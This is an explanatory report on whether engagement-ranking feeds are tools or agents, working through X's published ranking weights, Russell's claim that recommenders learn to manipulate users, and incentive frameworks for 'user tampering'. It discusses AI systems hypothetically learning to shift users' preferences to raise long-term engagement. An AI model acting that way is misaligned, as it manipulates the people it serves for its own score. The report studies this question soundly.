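# Are Engagement-Optimizing Recommender Systems Tools or Agents?

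## How a feed is ranked, and what "tool" and "agent" mean

A recommender system is software that chooses items for a person from a collection too large to look through, such as the videos on YouTube, the products on Amazon, or the posts on Facebook, TikTok or X. On social media, the result is a feed, the scrolling list of posts a user sees when they open the app. Most large platforms rank their feeds mainly by predicted engagement. Engagement is a score built from a user's moment-to-moment actions, such as clicks, likes, comments and watch time.

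Researchers disagree about whether such a system is an agent. Some argue that it behaves like one, changing its users so that they engage more. Skeptics answer that the software only predicts what people will do, and that the company or the training process does any optimizing. People on both sides sometimes fail to distinguish three claims. The first is that feeds influence users, meaning that recommendations have some effect on people's beliefs, habits or preferences. The second is that changing users would raise a feed's score. The third and most contentious, which this report calls steering, is that a feed influences users *because* doing so raises its score, and would stop if the score no longer rose. A feed could influence millions of people without any steering, much as the layout of a town influences where its residents shop.

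### From millions of posts to one feed

Large platforms build a feed in two stages. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, attribute this design to the size of the biggest catalogs, which by the 2010s held hundreds of millions of items, too many for any single ranking model to evaluate each time someone opens an app. The first stage, candidate selection, uses little computation to cut the catalog down to a shortlist. It can be crude because it only has to pick posts, not order them. The ranking stage then runs a slower, more accurate model on the shortlist and sorts it.

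X, formerly Twitter, draws its shortlist mainly from recent posts by accounts the user follows and from posts by other accounts that a retrieval model finds, according to the documentation that X (2026) released in May. The model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, does the same for every post, and returns the posts whose numbers match best. Filters drop duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked accounts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), a blogger's AI-assisted reading of X's August code, counts a few thousand candidates at the start of a request, 50 after scoring and 35 in the finished feed. The extra 15 make up for posts that later visibility checks remove.

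The people who run a platform care about advertising revenue and about users coming back next month. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, nobody has a good way to measure how a ranking decision about one post affects those goals. Platforms therefore use engagement as a proxy, since they can measure it right away for every post in the feed. They reason that an engaged user is more likely to return and to see more ads.

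How good a proxy engagement is for what viewers value depends on which actions are counted. YouTube at first relied heavily on click-through rate, the share of viewers who click on a video when it appears, so videos with misleading thumbnails and titles did well. Around 2011–2012 it moved to watch time. Gamba and colleagues found two explanations for the move. One is that watch time was better evidence that viewers thought a video worth finishing, and the other is that it converted more directly into advertising. Both can be true. It is still unclear whether watch time tracks what viewers value in retrospect.

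### The score

Platforms usually combine several kinds of engagement by giving each kind a weight. For one user and one post:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The sum runs over the types of action, and each probability is the predicted chance that this user will take that action after seeing this post.

Suppose a like has weight 1 and a comment has weight 15. Post A, a holiday photo, has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.002 chance of a comment, so it scores 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13. Post B, a provocative question, has a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a comment, so it scores 0.04 + 0.15 = 0.19. Post B goes first, although fewer people would like it. (These probabilities are on the generous side. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay puts the engagement rate below 1 percent on most platforms and a little over 5 percent on TikTok.)

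X's documentation contains the same formula. It lists fifteen predicted actions, including replying, reposting and following the author, and gives negative weights to unwelcome ones such as muting, blocking and reporting. X released the actual values on August 13, 2026, in what it called "the code that affects a post's visibility in the For You timeline" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). Antipov (2026), in the Russian-language report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists the weights: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for following the author, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link, −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. With X's like and reply weights, post B in the example still narrowly outscores post A, 0.07 to 0.06.

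The weights multiply the chance that this particular viewer will do something, not a count of what other people have done. Some readers of the code divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added a note the next day to correct this. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so they need a very large weight to matter at all. If the model gave post B a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a report from this viewer, the score would fall by 0.0234, or about a third.

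After computing the sum, X lowers the score of each further post by the same author, reshuffles the list for variety, and multiplies by 0.75 the score of any post from an account the user does not follow. The last step can reverse the order in the example. If post B comes from an account the user does not follow and post A is an original post from one they do, B's score drops to 0.0525 and A ranks first.

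### How a ranking model learns from past behavior

The probabilities come from the ranking model, which is trained to predict how a user will engage with each candidate post. Each record in its training data combines the data the platform had about a user, a post it showed them, and what they did next. By the Knight First Amendment Institute essay's estimate, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years generates more than half a million such records.

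During training, the model takes an entry with the outcome left out and produces a probability, say 0.04 for a like. A penalty measures the error. A common choice is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what happened. The penalty is −ln 0.04, or about 3.2, if the user liked the post, and −ln 0.96, or about 0.04, if not. An optimization procedure makes small adjustments to the model's internal numbers to reduce the total penalty, and repeats this over an enormous number of entries. The average penalty is lowest when posts that the model gives a 4 percent chance of a like get likes 4 percent of the time.

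Log loss rewards accurate predictions, whether the user likes a post or ignores it. A model that correctly predicts that a user will ignore everything achieves a low loss. The push toward high engagement comes from a separate, later step that puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. Much of the later argument depends on this distinction between predicting and sorting.

Roughly, the model learns how users similar to this one engaged with posts similar to this one. In a toy example from the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, some people like funny videos and others like informative ones. A technique called matrix factorization can recover both traits from a table of past reactions, without labels for either, and then predict how a person will react to a video they haven't seen. X now uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, which takes the user's engagement history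 as input. X says it has eliminated every hand-engineered feature. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, computational social scientist Gregor Wiedemann warned that the newer code is less transparent than it looks. Earlier versions openly contained measurements concerning Elon Musk's posts and partisan content, whereas a trained model now controls the selection.

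### Four things that people call "the algorithm"

A policy is the rule that turns a system's data about a user into the posts it shows. It covers the whole pipeline: candidate selection, the ranking model, the weights, the adjustments and the sort. A *frozen policy* is that rule after training, with no further updates. The feed can still change, because the user's recent behavior is one of the policy's inputs. Someone who starts to linger on boxing videos may see more boxing tomorrow, even though no number inside the model has changed.

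Platforms usually keep updating the model on data that its own recommendations helped to produce, a process called the *retraining loop*. The data cannot include a user's reaction to a post that the user never saw. Platforms partly make up for this by exploring. For example, X's code can lift one little-seen post by a small author to around the 15th or 16th place in the feed, which gives the post a chance to collect reactions. Exploration helps the platform learn whether a user has some interest, but as the Knight First Amendment Institute essay remarks, it may also create that interest.

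The *experiment loop* is the company's cycle of testing changes on random groups of users and keeping those that improve its metrics. X's code contains evidence of this loop. Antipov reports that some settings of the lift for small authors vary by experiment group. Another mechanism can withhold a fixed percentage of post-and-viewer pairs for testing, although X had set that percentage to zero in August. Experiments can change parts of the system that retraining doesn't, including the weights and the app's design. They can also measure outcomes further in the future than those the ranking model predicts. For example, a two-month test can count how many people still use the app at the end.

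*The company* itself chooses the metrics, decides what to test and can overrule the results. *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (Engadget, 2026) reported that Nikita Bier of X announced a change in July 2026 to show people's posts more often to "mutuals", users who follow each other. The August code contains a boost of this sort, which raises the weight on a reply from 5 to 20 for original posts between mutuals. If the author of post A is a mutual and the author of post B is not, A's score rises from 0.06 to 0.09 and A overtakes B. The order changes because people at X changed a weight, while the model's predictions about the user stay the same.

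Companies often change these weights. In 2023 a documentation file for Twitter's ranker gave a reply 27 times the weight of a repost, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. By August 2026 the ratio was five to one. Musk announced two more changes in October, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*, so the August weights may be out of date. Facebook made a larger change of the same type in 2018, when it switched to a score called "meaningful social interactions".

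So when someone claims that "the algorithm" learned to promote outrage, it matters which of these they mean. A frozen policy learns nothing further. A retraining loop could pick up a pattern that no employee noticed. An experiment loop might keep a change because a metric rose, even if nobody at the company knows why it rose. An executive might also order a change.

### One response or many

A system is *myopic* if its training counts only the response to the present recommendation. It is *long-horizon* if its training counts engagement summed over many future interactions. Such a sum often gives later engagement a little less weight:

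total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the engagement now, r₁ the engagement at the next step, and γ a number between 0 and 1.

Under the invented weights used earlier, post A scored 0.13 and post B scored 0.19, so a myopic system ranks B first. But if B irritates the user, engagement might be only 0.10 on each of the next two visits, compared with 0.18 after A. Without discounting (γ = 1), B then totals 0.39 over the three visits and A totals 0.49, so long-horizon training favors A. That result is better for the user, but nothing in the calculation favors the user's interests. If B made the user more quarrelsome, and so more likely to comment on every later visit, the same sum could favor B by a wide margin. In both cases, training takes into account how a post affects the user's later behavior.

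X's published ranker looks myopic by this definition. Each prediction concerns one viewer and one post, and X built the transformer so that candidate posts cannot affect one another's scores. The formula has no term for what the viewer does later. It gives a predicted follow a weight of 4, and following someone changes a feed for a long time, but the model still predicts only the immediate tap.

*Reinforcement learning* means training a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, often over many steps. It judges a choice by the reward that followed, unlike log loss, which compares a prediction with what happened. A recommender trained this way to maximize engagement over many steps is a long-horizon system, and some platforms have deployed such recommenders. Reinforcement learning can also be myopic, counting only the reward from a single step. For example, X's code includes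 a "multi-armed bandit", off by default, which tries out little-seen posts and picks whichever has the most promising rate of likes.

### Tool and agent

The distinction between tools and agents comes from an argument about machines much more powerful than recommender systems. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argued that the group had neglected this important distinction. *Tools versus agents*, a discussion of the critique, quotes the definitions. Both kinds of system first calculate which action would maximize some parameter P, given a data set D. A tool then summarizes the calculation for a person, including the action's likely effects and the alternatives, while an agent carries the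 action out.

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans a route better than most people could, displays it and leaves the driving to the user. Another example was Watson, IBM's question-answering system, which could list its top answers with a score for each or go into an "agent mode" and play *Jeopardy!* So the difference between a tool and an agent may lie in a thin outer layer around the same calculation. Karnofsky expected general-purpose AI to take the tool form by default. According to *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that building a tool AI is far from trivial and that it was not obvious AI would develop that way.

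By these definitions, a ranking model is a tool by design. Engineers built it to return a table of probabilities for other parts of the system to use. It does less than Karnofsky's tools, which, like his agents, search for the action that maximizes some quantity. In a feed, the weighted sum and the sort perform that step, using the responses the model predicts.

The policy as a whole is harder to classify. It calculates which posts score highest and shows them without an employee approving the list. Taken literally, that is calculating and executing, which would make the policy an agent, but a spam filter does the same and few people would call it an agent in any sense worth worrying about. The whole feed could also be called a tool, since users decide for themselves which of its suggestions to read, just as a driver can ignore a suggested route. The answer depends on whether the "action"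 is showing a post or reading it. Saying that the feed behaves as if it were maximizing engagement doesn't help much, because, as Karnofsky pointed out, one could fit a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) to any set of actions, including those of Google Maps.

The comparison with Google Maps is weakest when it comes to what P is. A route planner is designed to shorten a trip, and trip length depends mostly on roads and traffic. A feed's score predicts the user's own behavior, so a change in the user can change the score.

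## The argument that ranking systems change users to make them predictable

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that feeds already exploit this. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that a feed designed to maximize clicks gets the most by changing users' preferences "so that they become more predictable", rather than by simply showing people things they like to click on. It is easier to choose posts that predictable users will click on. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. Zach Freitas-Groff, posting as zdgroff (2021), quoted the passage in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* and asked whether anyone had evidence for it.

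Written out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. A platform scores its ranking system on clicks.
2. Recommendations can change what users want.
3. Some users, such as those with extreme political views, are easier to predict, and the system gets more clicks from them.
4. The system can find out which recommendations turn people into users of this kind.
5. So the system learns to change users in order to get more clicks.

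The conclusion that the algorithm steers users follows from the other four steps only if training gives a recommendation credit for clicks that come later. Russell supplies the missing step by comparing the algorithm to "any rational entity", which learns to modify its environment, in this case the user's mind, to get more reward. But his notion of an agent is broad. In an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), he counted a thermostat as an agent because it senses the temperature and acts on it. A thermostat doesn't learn to change which temperature the residents prefer, and a feed could likewise be an agent in this sense without steering anyone.

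### Russell's later statements

Russell has repeated the claim several times since 2019, with varying confidence. When the World Economic Forum interviewer asked whether algorithms are destroying society, he replied that "we actually don't know the answer", because social media companies keep the data to themselves. He then said that algorithms have learned to manipulate people, "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built". In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), given to a US Senate subcommittee that July, he based his claim about the mechanism on theoretical analysis and simulations, and his claim that extreme users are predictable on common sense. He added that company secrecy made large-scale tests impossible. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), for a Senate forum on AI that December, he wrote without these qualifications that recommender systems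 "learn to manipulate humans and polarize societies", and also that they are "very simple algorithms".

The paper Russell cited in July, which he co-wrote, supports a narrower claim. According to *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), systems "trained via long-horizon optimization" have a direct incentive to manipulate users. Roughly, a system has an incentive to do something if doing it would raise its score, whether or not the system ever learns to do it. Russell's testimony applies the conclusion to recommender systems in general. X's published ranker looks myopic, so it doesn't appear to be the kind of system the paper describes.

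Accounts of how ranking systems change users have also varied. In 2019, Russell said the systems make users more predictable. In the 2022 interview, he said they make users "more susceptible to clicking" on whatever comes next, and in both 2023 documents he returned to predictability. Carroll and colleagues write of preferences that are easier to satisfy. These are different changes, since a user who ignores every post is perfectly predictable but earns the platform nothing.

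Predictability increases clicks when it helps the system find a post that the user will click on. Suppose a user wants politics on half of their visits and cooking on the other half. They click on the top post 20 percent of the time if it matches the topic they want and never if it doesn't. A system that can't tell which topic they want gets a click on 10 percent of visits, whichever topic it puts first. If the user loses interest in cooking and wants politics every time, the system can always put politics first and get a click on 20 percent of visits, even though the user is no more likely than before to click on a political post when they want politics. So Russell's mechanism is possible, but it depends on the platform sorting posts to get clicks. The ranking model itself is trained to predict accurately. Under log loss, the best achievable average penalty is about 0.06 for a user who clicks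 on 1 percent of posts and about 0.20 for one who clicks on 5 percent. If a system did change users to lower that penalty, making them click less would help.

The first step refers to clicks, but platforms no longer score posts on clicks alone. Replacing "clicks" with "engagement" corrects this without changing the rest of the argument.

### Are people changeable, and are extreme users easier to predict?

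Russell's case that feeds can change people rests on repetition. Each nudge is small, but a heavy user gets hundreds a day. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022), a talk that starts from Russell's claim, lists some psychological mechanisms that could cause such changes. One is mere exposure, the tendency to like a type of content more after seeing more of it. The talk also cites a 2012 experiment by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, who secretly altered the preferences that participants had just recorded. Participants often changed their views to match the false record. This is good evidence that stated views are easy to move, at least for a while, but finding out how far an actual feed moves them takes experiments on real users.

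The claim that extreme users are easier to predict is weaker. Common sense could also suggest that a contented viewer of mainstream news is easy to predict. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020) sorted users into six clusters according to the political content they watched. In every cluster, including the moderate ones, the typical member gave more than 90 percent of their attention to a single category. More than 70 percent of users got at least 80 percent of their content from one category. This measures how concentrated people's viewing is, which isn't quite the same as how predictable their next click is. Still, it gives no sign that extreme viewers are unusual in watching mostly one category.

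If moderates are just as predictable as extremists, part of Russell's argument still holds. A system could gain by narrowing people's tastes, but it might narrow them to boxing or the evening news. His prediction of political polarization depends on the stronger premise that extremists are more predictable than other people with settled habits, or that they click more. The same YouTube study found that far-right content made up only a small portion of what people watched on the site. That would be a little surprising if pushing people to the far right were an easy way to raise engagement.

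### Noise and present tastes

Freitas-Groff posted his question in April 2021 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. He was sure that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change its users, but he doubted that existing ones did. He argued that making people more predictable is hard, so for the algorithms of the time, any gain from doing it would be swamped by noise and by the much larger gain from showing people what they already like.

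The engagement rates mentioned earlier, below 1 percent on most platforms and a little over 5 percent on TikTok, give some idea of the noise. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reported them in his March 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, citing a September 2022 industry benchmark for the TikTok rate. Platforms have rebuilt their ranking models since then, so these rates are out of date. Narayanan attributed the low rates more to people than to the algorithms, writing that "people are just not that predictable."

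A model can be accurate even when engagement is low, because it can correctly predict that most people will ignore a post. The figures are still evidence against the most dramatic reading of Russell, that feeds had already turned people into reliable clickers. They can't rule out a smaller effect, because nobody outside the companies knows what the rates would have been without it. A rise from 0.8 to 0.9 percent would be very valuable to a platform, but an outsider would never notice it.

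Nor does unpredictability in individuals prevent a system from learning about people in bulk. Narayanan makes this point himself: recommendations are imprecise for any one user but accurate in the aggregate. Suppose users click on 1 percent of posts, and seeing a certain kind of post raises this to 1.01 percent afterwards. To detect the change, compare two groups that each see n posts. Chance alone will typically move the difference between their click rates by about

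√(2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / n)

For the true difference of 0.0001 to be twice its standard error, each group needs about 8 million post views. One person who looks at 100 posts a day would take more than two centuries to supply that much data, but 80,000 such people would supply it in a day. The real requirement is higher because one person's clicks aren't independent of each other, but the largest platforms have more than enough users to meet it. So noise is a good reason to doubt that a feed works out how to change a particular user, but it gives little reason to doubt that the feed picks up a small effect common to many users.

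However, something has to compare users' later click rates. A company's experiments on random groups of users measure those rates, but a model trained only on immediate reactions never computes them.

It is harder to answer the objection that serving users' present tastes may get more clicks than changing them. Suppose 10 percent of the people who see a popular post click on it, and the post doesn't change them. Only 6 percent click on a polarizing post, but those who do then click on 11 percent of later top posts instead of 10. Showing the polarizing post loses 0.04 clicks now and gains 0.06 × 0.01 = 0.0006 clicks on each later visit, so it takes about 67 visits to make up the loss. If the change in the user were ten times as large, it would take about 7.

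Discounting future visits lowers the estimated value of showing the polarizing post. If each visit counts for 90 percent as much as the one before (γ = 0.9), all future visits together are worth 9 undiscounted visits, and the post's later gains never make up for its initial loss. At γ = 0.99, future visits are worth 99, which is enough to make up for the loss. This assumes that the change in the user lasts and that the user wouldn't have come across similar posts anyway. With numbers close to these, Freitas-Groff is right about systems that optimize over a few visits, but his argument is weaker for systems that optimize over months.

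Most of the forum replies didn't address these quantities. A commenter, nora, argued that if preferences are malleable in this way and the algorithms are strong enough to detect it, the pressure Russell describes is strong, and thought both conditions probably hold. The first condition is plausible, but the second is more or less what Freitas-Groff was disputing. The most concrete reply came from Flodorner, who pointed out that Facebook had experimented with deep reinforcement learning to adjust its notifications. The method, a deep Q-network, estimates the total future reward from each choice, which suggests at least some short-term planning. Flodorner became much more worried as a result, but conceded that the paper gave too little detail to show whether a myopic method would have worked as well.

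### New information or new preferences?

Freitas-Groff also objected that a recommendation can make people more predictable without changing their preferences. Freitas-Groff took Russell to be claiming a preference shift, meaning a change in what people want while their information and surroundings stay the same. Suppose YouTube recommends a channel a viewer has never heard of, and the viewer enjoys it and watches the next ten videos. The recommendation made the viewer more predictable and raised later engagement, but the viewer may want exactly what they wanted before and have only learned where to find it.

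Ozzie Gooen replied that the line between preferences and information is thin, and asked whether the division over abortion is a difference in preferences or in information. People disagree about abortion partly because they believe different things and partly because they care about different things, and years of watching one news channel could affect both. Gooen also pointed to anecdotes about people transformed by partisan news. If news channels change what people want, an algorithm that sends people to those channels changes it too.

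Freitas-Groff objected that the anecdotes are confounded, since people choose what they watch, and that it isn't clear whether the channels change viewers' preferences or just give them information, true or false. He added that a news channel works through prolonged exposure. To have the same effect, an algorithm would have to recommend such videos repeatedly, and the clicks on those videos should then affect its score far more than any later change in the viewer. Gooen found prolonged exposure plausible, given how much time people spend on YouTube and how often it had recommended the same clusters of videos to him. But he acknowledged that his explanation differed from Russell's. In his account, algorithms direct people to media that change them, and the algorithm needn't have learned anything about changing minds.

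Russell isn't consistent on this point. In the World Economic Forum interview, he defined preferences as a person's ranking of all possible futures. By that definition, learning about a new channel changes the person's guess about which choice leads to which future, but not the ranking itself. Yet in the same interview he said that reading the *Financial Times* changes your preferences, because you become better informed.

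A click raises the score by the same amount whether the system has informed the viewer or changed the viewer's preferences. A system could therefore steer people entirely by informing them. The distinction matters for judging harm, because few people would object to a feed that learned to introduce viewers to channels they go on to love.

### The by-product explanation

The most damaging reply to Russell came from reallyeli, a commenter on the original post, who asked why anyone should prefer Russell's explanation to a simpler one: people click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximizes clicks shows it to them.

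The simpler explanation starts with users who already find extreme posts hard to resist. The ranking model learns this from their past behavior and predicts a high click rate for such posts, so they appear near the top of the feed. Seeing more of them makes some users more extreme. Those users then click on more extreme posts, which adds to their click history and brings more of the same into their next feed. This cycle could radicalize a lot of people. The system ranks each post by the clicks it is expected to get today, so a post gains no advantage from changing users. Freitas-Groff said that he too favored this explanation and couldn't work out why Russell thought it was wrong.

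Very simple rankings seem to be enough to start such a cycle. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports this amplification for rankings that move up whatever people have already clicked on, with no model of what a reader will want next month. Participants in the study tended to click on news articles close to their own political stance, and often mistook extreme articles for moderate ones. So a person can contribute to the cycle without consciously preferring extreme articles.

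Users can even become more predictable, as Russell said they would, without the cause he proposed. Ashton and Franklin describe how popular items get recommended more, which makes them still more popular, while repeated exposure makes people like them more. The audience becomes more uniform and more predictable as a by-product. This suits the platform's owners, though Ashton and Franklin note that it is often unintended.

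Another commenter, SamClarke, questioned whether the difference matters, because training selects whichever model has the lowest loss. If changing users' preferences is a good way to get a low loss, it doesn't matter whether the model radicalizes anyone "intentionally". In response, reallyeli dropped the word and asked whether training would select a model that shows fewer extreme posts if those posts did *not* make people's views more predictable. If it would, the effect on users is part of why the system shows extreme posts, and Russell is right. But reallyeli guessed that training would select the same model anyway, because extreme posts also get clicks in the short term.

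This difference between influence and steering has practical consequences. If radicalization is a by-product of showing people what they click on, demoting extreme posts should mostly stop it. A system that had learned to change users to increase their later engagement might respond to the same demotion by finding another kind of post that has the same effect.

### Why radicalized users can't settle it, and what might

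Both explanations predict that a feed will show extreme posts, that people will click on them, and that some of those people will become more extreme and click more. So finding radicalized users, even in large numbers, doesn't favor either explanation. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) compared people whose views became more extreme over a year with people whose views stayed stable. The videos the first group watched scored 6.8 percent higher on markers of anger and 13 percent higher on markers of grievance. This result fits Russell's account and reallyeli's equally well, but it also fits a third possibility, that people who were already getting angrier looked for angry videos and YouTube's recommendations had little effect.

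Freitas-Groff suggested exposing one group of people to a recommender system and keeping another group away from it, then putting both in the same environment to see whether the first group has become more predictable. He admitted that this experiment wouldn't separate new preferences from new information. A larger problem, which reallyeli pointed out, is that it would measure what the system does to people but not show why.

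reallyeli's alternative was to give the algorithm a choice between two pieces of content. One is likely to get a click. The other is less likely to, but makes the people who do click on it more polarized. The popular and polarizing posts in the earlier example are such a pair. On the by-product explanation the system shows the popular post, since that gets more clicks now. If Russell is right, and the polarizing post makes users more predictable or otherwise raises later engagement by enough, the system gives up some clicks today and shows the polarizing one. Over the present visit and ten later ones, with the larger change in users (from 10 to 20 percent), the popular post yields 1.10 clicks on average and the polarizing post 1.12. The test works because it breaks the usual link between being extreme and being popular.

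In practice, the test would need controls. Platforms sometimes show posts just to learn how users respond, so a single choice of the polarizing post would prove little. A better version would add a third post with the same low click rate but no effect on later behavior. If the system favored the polarizing post over the third one, and stopped doing so when the experimenters removed the polarizing post's later benefit, that would be strong evidence of steering. Removing that benefit is easy in a simulation, where the experimenters write the rules for how users change. It is much harder with real people, and reallyeli wasn't sure that suitable posts exist.

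The outcome would probably depend on the system tested. A myopic ranker like X's should choose the popular post every time, apart from exploration and errors, unless retraining or the company's experiments make its scores reflect the later clicks. A system trained on months of engagement might well choose the other post.

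## What it means for a ranking system to have an incentive to change its users

The test reallyeli proposed is whether a feed gives up a click today to get more clicks later. A feed might not do this even if it would gain clicks overall. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides terms for the stages between a behavior being able to raise a system's score and the system actually behaving that way.

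"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" is about changes in a system's input data that the system's own outputs cause. A feed can cause such a shift by changing who uses the platform, for example by driving moderate users away, or by changing what the same people click on. Neither change is bad in itself. A collision alarm, for example, is supposed to change the data about crashes by making crashes rarer. Russell's worry is that a system will make its users easier to predict instead of getting better at predicting them.

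An incentive for a behavior is *present* if the behavior would raise the system's measured performance, and *absent* otherwise. A present incentive is *revealed* to a learner if training would produce the behavior more often than chance, given enough data and a large enough model. Otherwise it is *hidden*. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it ends up behaving that way. These definitions only concern what would raise measured performance and what training would produce, although the words may suggest someone looking for opportunities. For example, any model would score better on a test if it had memorized the answers, so that incentive is always present. Engineers hide it by keeping the test data out of training.

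Suppose a platform measures how accurately its feed predicts clicks, and some types of user are harder to predict than others. Driving away the less predictable users would raise accuracy, so the system has an incentive to do it. Myopic training can hide this incentive, because it does not connect today's recommendations with who turns up tomorrow. Krueger and colleagues found in simulations that a second layer of training, which compares whole systems over a longer period, can reveal it. Even then, the system might not pursue it, because working out which posts drive people away may be too hard, or another way of raising accuracy may work better.

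In these terms, Russell's argument shows at most that an incentive is present, not that training reveals it or that the system pursues it. These stages are hard to tell apart from outside. If a feed doesn't change its users, the incentive may be hidden, or the model may have failed to pursue it because of its small size, too little training or chance.

### Two posts over two days

Suppose a feed can show a user one of two posts today. The user has a 0.30 chance of clicking on post A, and seeing it leaves the chance of a click tomorrow at 0.30. The user has only a 0.20 chance of clicking on post B, but seeing it raises tomorrow's chance to 0.50. If the system counts tomorrow's click at a discount γ, the totals are

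A: 0.30 + 0.30γ

B: 0.20 + 0.50γ

B has the higher value when 0.20γ is more than 0.10, which means γ is above 0.5. A myopic system, with γ = 0, shows A.

| What the system counts | Score of A | Score of B | Post shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today only (γ = 0) | 0.30 | 0.20 | A |
| Tomorrow at γ = 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.35 | A |
| Tomorrow at γ = 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.65 | B |
| Tomorrow at γ = 0.9, but B no longer affects tomorrow | 0.57 | 0.47 | A |

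If the platform judges performance by total clicks over both days, B beats A by 0.70 to 0.60, so the incentive to show B exists however the engineers train the system. The system can detect this incentive only if it is trained on clicks from both days rather than today's click alone, and even then it could miss the difference among the noise if it has too little data.

The threshold of 0.5 depends on how long the change in the user lasts. If B's effect were permanent, γ would only have to exceed one third. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, call the clicks lost today the opportunity cost of influence. In their example, a user named Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. The first one he sees scores −100 and turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that scores +100. A system gains by showing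 them only if it counts more than two steps.

They also prove a general version for models in which a user has two possible states and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the average score after the change is higher than the best achievable average without it, a system that looks far enough ahead, without discounting future scores, always has an incentive to make the change. The proof is sound, but it assumes the user stays changed, and real users get bored and some delete the app.

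### Cutting the link

In the last row of the table, which is the important one for steering, B has no effect on tomorrow's clicks and everything else is unchanged. B's score falls to 0.20 + 0.30γ, which is below A's for every γ. The long-horizon system then goes back to showing A, which means it had shown B because of B's effect on the user.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) use "user tampering" to mean manipulating users' opinions to raise long-term engagement. A recommender "exploits" user tampering if, in some situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. The learning process must be the same in both cases. Engineers would therefore have to train the system twice, because a frozen policy would keep making the same recommendation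 in that situation even after they removed the effect on preferences.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes testing whether influence is goal-directed or incidental by checking whether its source would have adapted if the thing it affects had been different. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe effectively reduces the flow of water, but it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit would have chosen different prices if its customers had been different.

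The comparison between two worlds, if applied literally to a feed, can wrongly indicate an incentive to change users. Suppose that watching boxing turns people into boxing fans. A history full of boxing videos is then better evidence that someone is a fan than it would be if tastes were fixed. Even a myopic ranker will learn this and show more boxing to people with that history than it would in the other world. Its recommendations differ between the two worlds, although it gained nothing in training from creating fans. A cleaner test would let users change just as easily and remove only the credit the system receives for changing them.

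### The same case as a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph of decisions, chance events and scores, with arrows showing what affects what. An arrow into a decision instead shows what information the decision-maker has when choosing. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to work out what a system trained to maximize a score has an incentive to affect. Content recommendation is one of its two main examples.

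For the two posts, the diagram has one decision (today's post), one chance event that matters here (the user's opinions and tastes tomorrow) and two scores (today's click and tomorrow's). Two routes lead from the decision to a score:

today's post → today's click

today's post → tomorrow's tastes → tomorrow's click

In a causal diagram, an arrow runs from the user's recorded behavior to the system's decision, because the system uses that behavior to choose a post. The user's present tastes affect the recorded behavior, today's click, and tomorrow's tastes.

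Kasirzadeh and Evans use an example to show why the diagram must represent users' tastes separately from their recorded behavior. Two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article about federal politics. So something outside the record affects their clicks. Recommendations can change this hidden variable, and thereby affect later clicks, even if the system doesn't observe or represent it.

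The second route gives the system what Everitt and colleagues call an *instrumental control incentive* on the user's tastes. Informally, there is one if the system could change its score by choosing the effect on tastes separately from everything else that its decision affects. Formally, let U be the total score, and let X_d be the value that a variable X would have taken if the decision had been d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy and some possible decision d,

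E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U]

where E is the expected value, given what the system knows when it chooses.

With γ = 0.9, the best policy shows B, for an expected total of 0.65. If the system still showed B today but the user ended up with the tastes they would have had after A, the total would drop to 0.20 + 0.27 = 0.47. Because the totals differ, the system has an incentive to change the user's tastes. A myopic system is scored only on today's click, so changing tomorrow's tastes would not affect its score.

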